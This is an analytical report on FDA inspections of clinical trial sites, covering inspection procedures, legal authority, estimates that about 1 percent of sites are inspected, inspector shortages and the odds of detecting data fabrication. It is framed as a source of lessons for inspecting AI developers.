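# Announced and unannounced inspections of clinical trial sites, and what they imply for inspecting AI developers

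## What does the FDA check when it inspects a clinical trial site?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on the results of clinical trials, which test drugs on people, when it decides whether a company may sell a drug. Companies start the trials, doctors in hospitals, clinics and private practices carry them out, and the FDA receives the data afterwards. The agency sends inspectors to some of the trial sites to check whether it can trust the data and whether the doctors treated participants properly.

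The FDA inspects trial sites under its bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) programme, which dates from 1977, according to the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2025), one of the manuals its inspectors follow. The agency inspects only about one trial site in a hundred, and it usually gives the site notice. Inspectors of AI developers will also have to choose how much to check and whether to give notice, and the FDA has almost fifty years of experience with both choices.

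### Who answers for what in a trial

The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, starts the trial and is responsible for it. It must notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people in the United States, and it submits the data with a marketing application when the research is complete. During the trial, it must ensure that the doctors follow the protocol, the written plan that sets who may enrol, what dose they get and which measurements the staff take at each visit. A sponsor may transfer some of these duties to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others. The transfer must be in writing, and under the FDA's *Compliance Program Guidance Manual* (2001), a firm that fails in the duties it took on is subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor. Sponsors and contract research organisations employ monitors to check the trial sites' work.

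The clinical investigator, generally a doctor, is responsible for the trial at one site. *Clinical Investigator Site Inspections* (Coquia, 2023), a training talk for investigators, lists their duties as following the protocol and the regulations, protecting participants, obtaining their informed consent, getting ethical approval and keeping control of the experimental drug. An institutional review board, a committee separate from the sponsor and the investigator, gives the ethical approval. It examines the protocol for ethics and safety before the trial begins and reviews the study periodically while it runs. Most boards are based at universities and hospitals, and some are independent organisations.

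The FDA can inspect any of these parties. In *Clinical Research* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the FDA's inspections of drug research from fiscal year 2012 to March 2023. Clinical investigators accounted for 57 percent of them, review boards for 11 percent, and sponsors or contract research organisations for 8 percent. Nearly all the rest were of organisations that conduct bioequivalence and similar studies, which measure how the body absorbs a drug. Makers of generics use these studies to show that their copy behaves like the original. An inspection at a hospital covers only a single clinical investigator and the specific study that doctor ran.

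### The course of an inspection

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research chooses the study and the site. An inspector from a separate FDA field office then visits, sometimes with a specialist from the centre. The site normally gets a telephone call some days ahead.

When inspectors arrive, they show their credentials and hand over Form 482, the "Notice of Inspection", which the site does not receive beforehand. Outside the United States, they show credentials but issue no form. At the opening meeting, they explain how many studies and patients they plan to cover and which data they will verify. They interview the clinical investigator about how the sponsor chose the site, how staff recruited patients and what went wrong. They also look at the examination rooms, the laboratory space and the drug storage area.

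After that, the inspectors mostly read records. Coquia says they are essentially checking whether the site followed the protocol and complied with the regulations. Some records cover the study as a whole, such as correspondence with the review board, training logs, financial disclosures and the sponsor's monitoring reports. Others cover individual patients, such as signed consent forms, visit worksheets, laboratory results and progress notes. The inspectors compare the original data in the patient records with the data the FDA received, a step known as source data verification. They look in particular at the primary endpoint, which is the main measurement used to judge the drug, and at adverse events, laboratory values and departures from the protocol. If a patient's chart records a hospital stay and the submitted data do not, the site or the sponsor has left out an adverse event. If the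 records are electronic, the inspectors can also view the audit trail, which shows who changed an entry and when.

*Maria E. De La Torre Silva, M.D* (2026), an FDA warning letter from July 2026, gives an example of what inspectors find. Between 26 June and 15 July 2025, they examined two trials run by this clinical investigator in Florida. In one trial, patients took home sealed kits of 35 sachets and reported their doses. For six patients, the FDA compared the doses they reported with the site's own ledger of returned sachets and the returns the site had entered in the trial's electronic database. One patient had reported 18 doses, but the ledger showed one used sachet and 34 unused ones, and the database showed no returned sachets. Another had reported 17 doses, but the ledger showed all 35 sachets returned unused.

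In May 2025, before the inspection, the sponsor was closing out the site remotely when it noticed that the kits still had their tamper-resistant seals on both ends, and it doubted that the dispensing records were accurate. The FDA did not say in its letter whether this prompted the inspection. The inspectors also found a patient who was in two trials at once, which the protocol of one trial prohibited.

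An inspection ends with a closing meeting, at which the inspector goes through the findings. Few of these should surprise the site, because the FDA, in *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025), asks inspectors to discuss observations as they arise, or daily, when time permits. If the inspector thinks the site may have departed from the regulations, the site also receives a written list of observations, Form 483. Anantha (2024), in *Clinical Investigator Inspection Readiness*, stresses that the items on this form are one inspector's observations of possible deviations. The centre decides whether they are violations.

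A site does not have to answer a Form 483, but the FDA encourages a written reply within 15 business days and generally considers a reply that arrives in that time before it acts. It wants the site to address each observation separately, say whether it agrees, and explain what it has corrected or will correct and by when, with supporting documents. The Florida clinical investigator answered on 4 August, the fourteenth business day. She acknowledged the double enrolment and pointed out that the patients had used the kits at home. She also reported that the study had closed, that the sponsor would not use the site's data, that the site had returned the money and that she would do no more research. The FDA still found the reply inadequate, in part because it did not explain how she would prevent such violations if she resumed research. It sent a warning letter a year after the inspectors had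 left.

### Purposes and results

Most inspections support the review of a marketing application. GAO estimated that 77 percent did from fiscal year 2012 to March 2023. The research is generally complete by then, and the FDA wants to know whether the data it has received are sound before it decides on the drug. These inspections also take priority when the FDA is short of inspectors, because it has committed to deadlines for reviewing applications (ten months for an ordinary brand-name drug, six for a priority one).

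Surveillance inspections are routine compliance checks that can take place at any time, though in practice they are mostly of institutional review boards. A for-cause inspection follows a complaint, a report or another sign of trouble, such as an allegation that a doctor has falsified data. The drug centre evaluated more than 1,000 complaints and referrals about trial conduct in 2025, according to the FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It reviewed a little over 590 inspections and remote assessments for all purposes that year, so many of those complaints probably did not lead to a visit. FDA staff do not always use GAO's three categories. Anantha and Coquia, for example, both classify application inspections as "routine/surveillance".

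After the visit the inspector writes a report, and reviewers at the drug centre give the inspection one of three results:

- No action indicated: the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing significant enough to justify further action.
- Voluntary action indicated: the inspector found objectionable practices, but they fall short of the threshold for regulatory action, and the FDA leaves it to the site to correct them.
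- Official action indicated: the violations are serious enough for regulatory action.

Official action is often a warning letter. In more serious cases, the FDA starts proceedings to disqualify the clinical investigator. A disqualified investigator can no longer test products the agency regulates.

The reviewers consider whether the evidence supports each observation, whether the conduct broke a regulation, and whether it made the data less reliable or put participants at significant risk. If the protocol is vague, a doctor who applies it inconsistently may still be complying with it, and the reviewers cannot count the inconsistency as a deficiency, although they can exclude that site's data when they assess the drug. Anantha describes two cases that led to official action. In one, children in a trial received roughly ten times the maximum daily dose, which endangered them. In the other,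 the person who scored patients' depression was not supposed to know anything that might reveal who was on the drug and who was on placebo, but had also carried out physical examinations and seen blood pressure and heart rate readings. This harmed nobody directly, but it made the depression scores, on which the trial depended, less reliable.

Results this serious are rare. GAO found that 3 percent of inspections from fiscal year 2012 to 2020 ended in official action. *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, a legal education body, covers some 5,600 bioresearch inspections, a slightly broader category, from fiscal year 2019 through 2024. About 1.7 percent of those ended in official action and roughly 22 percent in voluntary action. The official action rates don't measure how common misconduct is, because they depend on which sites the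 FDA picks and where it sets the threshold for official action.

### What the law permits and what it requires

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets out the FDA's inspection powers, and Congress added a paragraph on research, section 704(a)(5), in December 2022. Under this paragraph, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the agency may enter places that sponsors, their contractors, review boards or anyone else conducting a covered study have used for the research. Whoever runs such a place must let the FDA see and copy the records of how the study was conducted, what it found and how the staff analysed it. They must also give the FDA access to any electronic system that holds or processes those records, and to the equipment and written procedures used to create or handle them. Inspectors must come at reasonable times and act reasonably, and the usual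 protections for trade secrets apply.

The FDA already had this power before 2022. Congress wrote into the paragraph that it clarifies existing authority, and by then the agency had been inspecting trial sites for 45 years. The FDA can now also require sites to send records before an inspection or in place of one. Until fiscal year 2023, sites took part in these remote regulatory assessments voluntarily. The FDA does not count a remote assessment as an inspection.

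The FDA may inspect trial sites, but GAO found no statute or regulation that requires it to inspect them or any other party to a trial. The agency plans its yearly number of inspections based on its staffing and how many it did in earlier years.

Fewer rules also apply to most bioequivalence studies for generic drugs, a large group that is exempt from the regulations that govern other trials. The researchers must obtain consent and ethical review, keep samples of the drug and report serious adverse events, but no specific rule requires them to follow their protocol or keep their study records. An inspector may therefore find that such a study was run badly but have no violation to cite. When GAO reported in 2024, the FDA had begun to revise these regulations but had postponed the draft five times.

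### How trial sites differ from drug factories

The FDA also inspects drug factories, using the same forms and the same three results, so the two programmes are easy to confuse. Factories must register with the FDA, which had about 4,800 on its list in October 2022, but trial sites do not register. One FDA database that covers only some clinical investigators contains more than 350,000 names collected since the 1990s, and many of these people take part in only one study. The law requires the FDA to inspect drug factories according to risk, whereas it inspects trial sites at its discretion.

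Inspections of factories and trial sites also differ in purpose. A factory makes drugs year after year, so a fault that an inspector finds can be corrected in later batches. At a trial site the study is usually over, and it is too late to correct the patients' doses. FDA officials told GAO that their main concern at trial sites is whether the data are reliable. The FDA also takes enforcement action against factories much more often. It reports that in 2025 its drug centre sent more than 125 warning letters to drug manufacturers and 14 to clinical investigators and sponsors.

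Most of the public argument about surprise inspections concerns factories, and applying its conclusions to trial sites would require further evidence. An inspector who arrives at a factory unannounced can watch an ordinary day's production. At a trial site, dosing has often finished, so the inspector has to rely on records, leftover drug and the staff's recollections. Advance notice would help a dishonest site mainly by giving it time to alter records or fill in missing ones. Some of the 15 FDA inspectors whom GAO interviewed raised this concern about remote assessments, where a site can edit or create documents after the FDA requests them.

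## What share of trial sites does the FDA inspect?

The estimate that the FDA inspects about 1% of trial sites comes from two reports by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The 2007 report estimates coverage over six years of trials, and the 2010 report counts the sites of the trials that supported a single year's approvals. Both reports are old, and the FDA keeps no full list of trial sites from which to calculate a current figure.

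### The 2007 estimate

The HHS Office of Inspector General, in *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), counted 2,856 FDA visits to trial sites from fiscal year 2000 to 2005, though the report's own table gives 2,855. The count includes trials of drugs (1,342 visits), medical devices and biologics (products such as vaccines and gene therapies). It excludes bioequivalence studies, and also inspections of review boards, which generally do not take place at a trial site.

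The number of sites was harder to establish, because the FDA did not know it. The office started from the 15,268 applications to begin testing a product on people that the FDA had received in those six years. To find out how many sites a typical trial has, it drew a random sample of 150 trials from the public registry of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. It discarded 43 of them, which were duplicates, listed no sites or had ended early. The other 107 had a weighted average of 23 sites each. The rest is arithmetic:

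- 15,268 applications × 23 sites = about 350,000 sites
- 2,855 inspections ÷ 350,000 sites = 0.8 percent

The office reported that the FDA inspected 1 percent of trial sites. Because the inspections and the applications both cover six years, this is roughly the chance that an inspector ever visits a given site, not a yearly rate. The FDA made fewer than 500 such visits a year on average.

The sample was small, so the average of 23 sites per trial could be off by eight in either direction. With 15 sites per trial, the total falls to about 229,000 and the share inspected rises to 1.2 percent. With 31, the total rises to about 473,000 and the share falls to 0.6 percent.

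That range reflects only the luck of the draw. The method has other weaknesses, and they don't all push the same way:

- The calculation treats each application as one trial. An application can cover several trials, which would mean more sites and lower coverage. It can also cover one small study at a single clinic, which would mean fewer.
- Trials that take place entirely abroad need no such application, so the estimate misses their sites.
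- The registry existed to tell the public about treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and it left out most device trials. The office applied the registry's average to device applications anyway. If device trials tend to have fewer sites, 350,000 is too high.
- Inspectors who verify data usually arrive two or three years after a trial ends. Many of the inspections therefore concerned trials that had begun before 2000, and the office divided them by the sites of newer trials.

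CenterWatch, a trade publication, noted when the report came out that others put the number of sites much lower. The estimates may differ partly because they define a site differently. The office counts a clinic once for every trial it runs, so a clinic with ten trials counts as ten sites.

These problems make the second digit of the estimate meaningless, but they are unlikely to change its order of magnitude. Coverage would have been 5 percent only if there had been about 57,000 sites, a sixth of the estimated number.

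### The 2010 count

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) avoided most of these problems by counting real sites. The office started with the 129 drug and biologic applications with clinical trial data that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. It reviewed the trial reports, mainly those for pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence of a product's safety and efficacy. After removing duplicates and trials with incomplete data, it compared the sites of the remaining 193 trials with the FDA's inspection records.

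| Location | Trial sites | Inspections | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,459 | 102 | 1.9 percent |
| Abroad | 6,485 | 45 | 0.7 percent |
| Total | 11,944 | 147 | 1.2 percent |

If an inspector checked several trials during one visit, the office counted each trial separately, so there were somewhat fewer than 147 visits. The sites in the table are the ones the FDA has most reason to check. The table mostly leaves out early studies and trials of products that their makers abandoned. The FDA probably visits those sites less often, since most of its inspections support the review of an application.

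The report's main concern was how much of the evidence came from abroad. Of the 121 applications for which the office could determine this, 80 percent contained foreign data, and ten contained only foreign data. Foreign sites enrolled 78 percent of the patients. A few very large biologics trials inflate that figure, including one in Sweden with almost 83,000 participants at 14 sites. For drugs alone, 57 percent of patients were abroad.

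The office also reported that the FDA was 16 times more likely to inspect a domestic site than a foreign one, and the press repeated this figure, for example in PsychiatryOnline's *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* (2010). In the table, the domestic rate is only 2.7 times the foreign one, and this is the better number for comparing one American site with one foreign site. The figures differ because, as the appendix explains, the statistical model behind the 16 treated each country in each trial as one case and looked at whether the FDA had inspected any site there. American sites far outnumbered those of any other country (5,098 in the drug trials, against 1,064 in Germany, which came second), so the United States had many more chances of at least one inspection. The 16 is also a ratio of odds, which differs somewhat from a ratio of probabilities.

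Foreign inspections were also unevenly spread. The trials took place in 72 countries, and the FDA inspected sites in 20 of them. The other 52 countries had 16 percent of all sites and 21 percent of all patients. The FDA inspected no sites in Peru, which had the fourth-largest number of patients, more than 13,000.

FDA officials gave the office practical reasons for this. Inspectors generally had one week for a foreign inspection, travel included, and could not easily stay longer if they found serious problems. They also had trouble getting work visas and translators. An inspection cost about $40,000, whether in the United States or abroad. At that price, inspecting all 11,944 sites for one year's approvals would have cost nearly $480 million.

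Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy organisation Public Citizen argued, in a statement quoted by PsychiatryOnline, that so few foreign inspections could lead the FDA to approve drugs on flawed data. This is plausible, but the office had not tested it. It compared the FDA's inspection rates for domestic and foreign sites, not the quality of their data.

### Sites, applications and patients

The HHS Office of Inspector General found in 2010 that the FDA inspected trial sites for almost all original applications, meaning those for a product it had not approved before. The figures above therefore do not mean that the agency approves 99% of drugs without an inspection. It was much less likely to inspect sites when a company wanted to change the label of a drug already on the market, for example to add a new use.

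The FDA can inspect a high share of applications but a low share of sites because it takes only a few sites from each application. An application for a brand-name drug may name dozens or hundreds of clinical investigators, and reviewers generally choose three to five to inspect, according to GAO. If they choose four out of 200, the FDA inspects 2 percent of the sites, and the application still counts as inspected.

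The inspected sites probably account for more than 1 percent of patients, because the main reason the FDA gave for choosing a site was that it had enrolled many patients. The office could not calculate how much more, because it did not have patient numbers for individual sites. An inspector may also read only some of the patient files at a site, so the share of files read may be lower than the share of patients at inspected sites.

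Applications for generic drugs typically contain only one or two bioequivalence studies, so a single inspection can cover most or all of the evidence from human subjects. But the FDA doesn't inspect for every application. It decides case by case, based partly on how risky the drug is and when it last inspected the organisation that ran the study.

Inspecting institutional review boards is another way to reach many trials with few visits, since a large board may oversee more than 500 trials in a year. From fiscal year 2000 to 2005, the FDA inspected an average of 214 boards a year. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that this was at most about 6 percent of all boards each year, and less than 40 percent over the whole period. Here the Inspector General could use a list kept by the HHS office that oversees federally funded research, though the list probably missed some boards. In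 January 2023, GAO again found that the FDA inspected relatively few boards and had not assessed whether it was inspecting enough.

### Where the inspectors go

The FDA has continued to favor domestic sites. GAO found that from fiscal year 2012 to March 2023, 72 percent of the FDA's inspections of clinical research on drugs took place in the United States and 28 percent abroad. Yet about two thirds of the clinical investigators named in a subset of applications for brand-name drugs worked abroad. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 72 percent includes inspections of review boards, sponsors and bioequivalence studies, but most inspections of clinical investigators were also domestic.

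FDA officials gave GAO two reasons for favoring domestic inspections. They said that when an application contains both domestic and foreign data, they are more interested in the American patients, because those patients took the drug alongside the usual American treatments. They also said that domestic inspections make better use of limited staff time. The first reason explains why American data matter more for judging how a drug will work in American practice, but it has no bearing on whether foreign data, which the FDA also relies on, were reported honestly.

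GAO counted 730 inspections in India over the same period, more than in any other foreign country. Canada was second with 192, followed by Poland with 140 and Germany with 133. The rest of the ten most inspected countries had fewer than 100 each, and China was tenth with 46.

Generic drugs probably explain much of India's lead. Half of the FDA's inspections of bioequivalence studies were abroad, often in India, so the 730 inspections don't measure how closely the agency watches ordinary trials in Indian hospitals. China had about four inspections a year. These counts cover only inspections of research, not the FDA's visits to Indian and Chinese drug factories.

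### The fall in inspections after 2017

The FDA's inspections of clinical research on drugs peaked in fiscal year 2017 and then fell by nearly half, according to GAO. Most of the fall came with the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the FDA suspended all inspections except those it considered critical to its mission. It resumed normal domestic inspections in July 2021 and began to resume normal foreign inspections in March 2022. Even so, it did 354 fewer inspections in fiscal year 2022 than in 2019.

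FDA officials said the number of marketing applications did not change over this period. The agency must therefore have inspected fewer sites per application, left more applications without any inspection, or done both, but GAO did not establish which.

Officials blamed a shortage of inspectors as well as the pandemic. Since 2017 the FDA has had a separate group of inspectors for research, and GAO followed its size:

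| Fiscal year | Filled posts | Vacant posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 108 | 8 |
| 2019 | 100 | 13 |
| 2020 | 101 | 16 |
| 2021 | 97 | 7 |
| 2022 | 86 | 19 |
| 2023 | 102 | 7 |

Over the six years, 73 inspectors left and 67 joined. The worst year was 2022, when 20 left and only 9 joined. Some moved to better-paid jobs in industry. Others found the travel hard, which takes up half of an inspector's time according to the job advertisements. Of those who left, 21 retired. When the FDA set up the group, it filled most of the posts with experienced people, many of them late in their careers.

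The table understates the loss, because a new inspector can't immediately replace an experienced one. A recruit needs up to a year before doing a basic domestic inspection alone, and two to three years before doing a foreign one. Meanwhile, experienced inspectors spend time training recruits instead of inspecting. By 2023 the FDA had filled most of its vacancies, but more than a fifth of the inspectors were new.

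Staff losses can't explain the whole decline. Filled posts fell by a fifth between 2018 and 2022, much less than inspections did, and the pandemic kept the remaining inspectors at home for part of that time. But between fiscal year 2018 and July 2023, the shortage kept inspectors from completing about 6 percent of the clinical research inspections assigned to them, and about 30 percent of clinical investigator inspections needed extra time.

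FDA officials told GAO that it would take about 220 inspectors, twice as many as they had, to fully meet the agency's needs. The added staff would help the FDA finish its planned inspections on time, but even doubling the number of inspections would raise coverage only from roughly 1 percent of sites to roughly 2 percent.

GAO recommended that the FDA find out which of its efforts to recruit and keep inspectors, such as higher pay and help with student loans, work. The FDA agreed, but in July 2025 it told GAO that it could not give a detailed update because HHS and the FDA were reviewing wider policies. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

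### Inspection totals since 2021

The number of inspections across the whole bioresearch monitoring programme has recovered since the pandemic. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, from the law firm HLC, gives totals of around 650 in fiscal year 2021 and over 1,000 in 2024. The 2025 total had also passed 1,000 when the firm had figures for only part of the year. *Common FDA Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Violations* (2024), from the law firm Goodwin, gives 1,073 for fiscal year 2023.

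These totals cover more than visits to trial sites. They include inspections for all of the FDA's product centres, including those for veterinary medicine and tobacco, and inspections of laboratories that do no research on people. About 79 percent of the 2023 total, or some 850 inspections, were of clinical investigators, review boards, sponsors and their contractors. The totals aren't directly comparable with GAO's, so they don't show whether inspections of drug trials are back at their 2017 level.

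In its metrics for fiscal year 2024, the FDA counts the inspections whose results it finalised that year, and it warns that this is not the number it carried out. On *BIMO Inspection Metrics*, the page where it publishes these reports, the FDA also says that the figures may differ from other inspection data on its website because its centres may have compiled them differently.

The 2007 report from the HHS Office of Inspector General allows a rough comparison over a longer period, because it gives yearly inspection totals for much the same groups that make up Goodwin's 79 percent. Those totals averaged 774 from 2000 to 2005, with a high of 854 in 2003. So the FDA did about as many of these inspections in 2023 as it had twenty years earlier. If the number of trial sites has grown since then, the share it inspects has fallen. One FDA official said in the 2010 report that sponsors were spreading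 their trials over more and more sites, with fewer patients at each, which is some evidence that the number of sites has grown.

### The missing list of sites

The HHS Office of Inspector General argued for a list of clinical trials because the FDA can't inspect trials it doesn't know about, and can't calculate what share it inspects without knowing how many there are. The office was especially concerned about trials in progress, where an inspector can still protect the participants. Three quarters of the inspections it examined were routine, and these were mostly of finished trials. It could not determine how many of the rest were of trials in progress, because none of the FDA's databases recorded this.

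The FDA also kept poor records of its own inspections. They were spread across six databases, and 48 percent of the entries in the only one that covered all inspections lacked a final result. The HHS Office of Inspector General therefore recommended one database for all inspections and another for all clinical trials. The FDA agreed to both, but said it would rather choose inspections by risk than commit to inspecting a fixed percentage of trials. It later said it was developing an internal list of all ongoing trials, according to the office's *Management Issue 7*.

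By 2010 the office was again asking the FDA for an internal database of trials. It had just requested the 129 applications approved in 2008, and the FDA could not find eight of them, all of which were on paper. The FDA again agreed to the database. It was testing a software tool for choosing which sites to inspect, and it described the tool's data as a partial solution.

In 2024 the FDA took a different position, with officials telling GAO that keeping a full catalogue of everyone involved in clinical research, or making them register, would not be an efficient use of resources. They said there are too many clinical investigators, and many run only a single study. The FDA inspects so few investigators that even with a list, it would still choose them mainly from marketing applications.

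The inspector general had asked for a list of trials, but the officials objected to a list of the people and organisations that run them, which would be much longer and would go out of date faster. Their objection is reasonable for application inspections, because the FDA learns from the application where the trial took place. It is weaker for trials in progress and for those that never lead to an application. The FDA may not even know that some early trials abroad exist. The objection also doesn't address the inspector general's second argument, that the agency can't measure its own coverage without a list.

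The FDA is now starting to receive a partial list of trial sites. In 2018 it published draft guidance that asks sponsors of brand-name drugs to submit details of the clinical investigators in their major studies in a standard electronic format. Officials estimated that 65 to 85 percent of original applications already followed the guidance by the time of GAO's report. They expected to finalise it in 2024 and make the format compulsory two years later. With these data, the FDA could calculate what share of sites it inspects for each new brand-name drug, but not for trials that never become part of an application.

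## What are the odds that misconduct at a site is caught and acted on?

Suppose a doctor invents results for some of the patients in a trial. Before the FDA acts against the doctor, its reviewers must choose that site for inspection, the evidence must still exist when the inspector arrives, the inspector must find it, and the drug centre must agree that the violation is serious. The odds that all four happen are the product of the odds at each step. If each step succeeded 70 percent of the time, all four would succeed only 24 percent of the time. In practice, the choice of site lowers the odds most, because reviewers choose so few sites.

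### How reviewers choose sites

When a company applies to sell a new brand-name drug, the FDA aims to hold a planning meeting within 45 days, or 30 for a priority application, and to identify the sites it wants to inspect. Officials told GAO that the FDA used to miss its deadlines for completing inspections because searching applications for sites took so long.

The drug centre therefore developed a software tool that ranks the clinical investigators in an application on 23 risk attributes. According to GAO, these include how many patients the site enrolled, the efficacy results there, how many patients died or had severe adverse events, and whether anyone had complained. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reported further examples from Jean Mulinde, a senior policy adviser at the FDA, including irregular data, outliers, the site's inspection history, the investigator's experience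 and information about the country. The FDA also uses the tool to judge risks to participants' rights and welfare and to assign inspections to reviewers, according to a privacy assessment by HHS.

PHUSE's *Standardizing Data within the Inspection Site Selection Process*, a project page from an association of clinical data specialists, lists the FDA's reasons for developing the tool. Trials had more sites than before, more of those sites were abroad, the number of inspections was limited, and the agency's method of choosing sites varied.

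Some of the attributes are signs that something may be wrong. For example, if a drug appears to work far better at one clinic than at the others, the staff there may have known which patients were taking it, or may have made up the results. Enrolment mainly measures how much a problem would matter, because a site with 80 patients can shift a trial's result more than a site with five. A site can therefore rank high without the FDA suspecting misconduct there.

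Staff at the drug centre then pick clinical investigators from the ranking, usually three to five. Findings at these sites can also lead the FDA to inspect the sponsor or its contract research organisation.

### What four inspections can catch

If the FDA chose sites at random, a standard formula would give the chance of inspecting at least one bad site:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

- N is the number of sites in the trial.
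- k is the number of bad sites among them.
- n is the number of sites the FDA inspects.
- C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

C(N, n) is the number of sets of n sites that the FDA could pick, and C(N − k, n) is the number of those sets with no bad site. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every bad site, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of picking at least one.

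For a trial with 100 sites and four random inspections, the results are:

| Bad sites among the 100 | Chance of inspecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 percent |
| 5 | 19 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent |
| 30 | 77 percent |
| 50 | 94 percent |

Four inspections are thus a poor way to find one dishonest doctor, but a fairly good way to find a problem that affects much of the trial, such as a contractor who trained the staff badly at half the sites. A few more inspections help only a little with rare problems. If five sites are bad, three inspections reach at least one of them 14 percent of the time and five inspections 23 percent. It takes 13 inspections for an even chance and 45 for a 95 percent chance.

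Inspecting a sample of sites suits the FDA's main purpose, which is to decide whether it can rely on the trial as a whole. One bad site out of 100 seldom changes the overall result unless it is very large. An earlier article in Applied Clinical Trials reported that the FDA was working on a model to calculate what the findings at a few sites imply for an entire application. Sampling is much less suited to protecting the patients at a particular site or holding a particular doctor to account.

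The FDA doesn't choose sites at random, and a good ranking improves these odds. Suppose it picks four of 100 sites by lottery, where the one bad site has five tickets, each other site has one, and a site's tickets are all removed once it is picked. The chance of missing the bad site is 99/104 × 98/103 × 97/102 × 96/101, or 82 percent, so the chance of inspecting it is 18 percent, compared with 4 percent if the FDA chose at random.

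The factor of five is an assumption, because GAO describes the tool but does not report how well it predicts misconduct. For inspectors to have an even chance of reaching the bad site, the ranking would have to make them about 18 times as likely to choose it as any other site. This may be realistic for a site with bizarre data and a history of complaints, but not for one that looks ordinary.

### Risk ranking or random choice

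A doctor who invents data can partly control how risky the site looks. Invented results that stay close to the trial's average will not be outliers, and a few invented adverse events will make the safety record look normal. New sites have no inspection history, and small ones score low on enrolment. If such a site is a fifth as likely to be drawn in the lottery as any other site, four draws will select it 0.8 percent of the time, whereas reviewers who always took the top four sites in the ranking would never select it.

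Random selection gives every site the same chance of inspection, and nobody can lower that chance by making a site's data look ordinary. But it wastes information the FDA already has, because a site with a credible complaint against it or impossible laboratory values gets the same 4 percent chance as every other site. With only four inspections per application, purely random selection would miss most of the sites that already look suspicious.

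The FDA could combine the two methods by choosing three sites with the help of the ranking and drawing the fourth at random from the rest. In the lottery above, this would lower the chance of inspecting the suspicious site from 18 to about 15 percent and raise the chance of inspecting the site that looks safer than average from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. For a single application this is not a good trade, since the FDA would lose about three percentage points on the suspicious site and gain less than one on the safer-looking site.

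The better argument for random inspections is that the FDA would learn how common serious violations are among trial sites in general, and whether the ranking helps inspectors find them. It can't tell either from its current results, which come almost entirely from sites that it chose for a reason. If inspectors found serious violations at 3 percent of both highly ranked and randomly chosen sites, the ranking wouldn't help them find violations, though it might still direct them to the sites that matter most to the result.

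The FDA could estimate the rate of serious violations precisely even if it inspected only a small share of sites, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many sites are drawn. If inspectors visited 300 random sites and found serious violations at nine, the true rate would probably lie between about 1.5 and 5.5 percent, whether there were 10,000 sites in total or 350,000. If they found none, the FDA could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 percent. These estimates would not include misconduct that inspectors overlook.

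Such a sample would take the FDA a few years. The agency did 537 inspections of clinical research on drugs in fiscal year 2022, according to Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues*. If the usual 57 percent of those were of clinical investigators, that is about 300 inspections. Choosing the sites for a quarter of them at random would give about 75 random inspections a year. If the FDA drew the sites from marketing applications, the results would not apply to trials that never lead to an application.

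### What is left to find

Inspectors often arrive two or three years after a trial has ended, because about 77 percent of inspections support a marketing application. At a training event that Applied Clinical Trials covered, Bhanu Kannon of the FDA's biologics centre advised sponsors to keep study records for up to five years, because the agency may need to visit long after a trial.

By then, staff may have left, and those who remain may not remember a visit from three years ago. Paper files and electronic audit trails should still exist, though a site with notice of the inspection may have time to tidy them.

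Inspecting late also lets the FDA rank sites using finished data. It can't tell that a site has unusually good results or unusually few adverse events until it has the results from all the sites. If it inspected early in a trial, it would have to choose sites with much less information, and it would use some of its inspections on drugs that their makers later abandon. But it could stop harm to patients while they were still taking the drug. Reviewers assessing an application have little reason to make that trade, but the programme is also meant to protect participants.

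Even if the evidence survives, the inspector has to find it. At a large site, an inspector may read only some of the patient files, so the sampling formula applies again. Suppose the site has 40 patients, the doctor invented two of them, and the inspector reads ten files at random. The chance of reading at least one false file is 44 percent. If the doctor invented eight patients, the chance is 92 percent.

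The inspector must then recognise that the file is false. Comparing the patient's chart with the data the FDA received reveals errors and omissions, but a doctor who invents a blood pressure reading can write the same number in both places. To detect this, the inspector needs a record that someone else made or that the doctor forgot to change, such as a laboratory's own report, an appointment book or a count of returned medication. In the Florida case described earlier, the site's ledger of returned sachets did not match the doses patients had reported.

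GAO gives no figure for how often inspectors miss misconduct. The FDA could estimate this rate by sending two inspectors to the same site separately and comparing their findings. If each found many problems that the other missed, there would probably be more that neither found.

### From finding to official action

From fiscal year 2012 to 2020, inspectors recommended official action for more than 3 percent of inspections, but the drug centre's reviewers downgraded nearly 60 percent of those recommendations to a less serious result. The reviewers raised a milder recommendation to official action in only 55 cases, less than 1 percent of the inspections with milder recommendations.

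GAO's numbers imply that inspectors recommended official action in roughly 5 to 7 percent of inspections. Government Executive reported that they did so in 3 percent, but that is GAO's figure for the final results, after the downgrades.

FDA officials told GAO that a site may later send documents it could not find during the inspection. Reviewers may also conclude that the conduct broke no regulation or did too little harm, and this can depend on the protocol's wording. If one protocol requires a test at a certain time and another merely allows it, skipping the test is a deficiency only in the first trial.

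These are legitimate reasons, and a second review should correct some of the inspectors' mistakes. We can't tell from a 60 percent downgrade rate how many of the downgrades were right. Reviewers see the site's written reply, which the inspector did not have during the visit. But they did not attend the inspection, and documents that turn up only afterward deserve some suspicion. An independent panel could read a sample of the downgraded cases without knowing the outcome and say what it would have decided.

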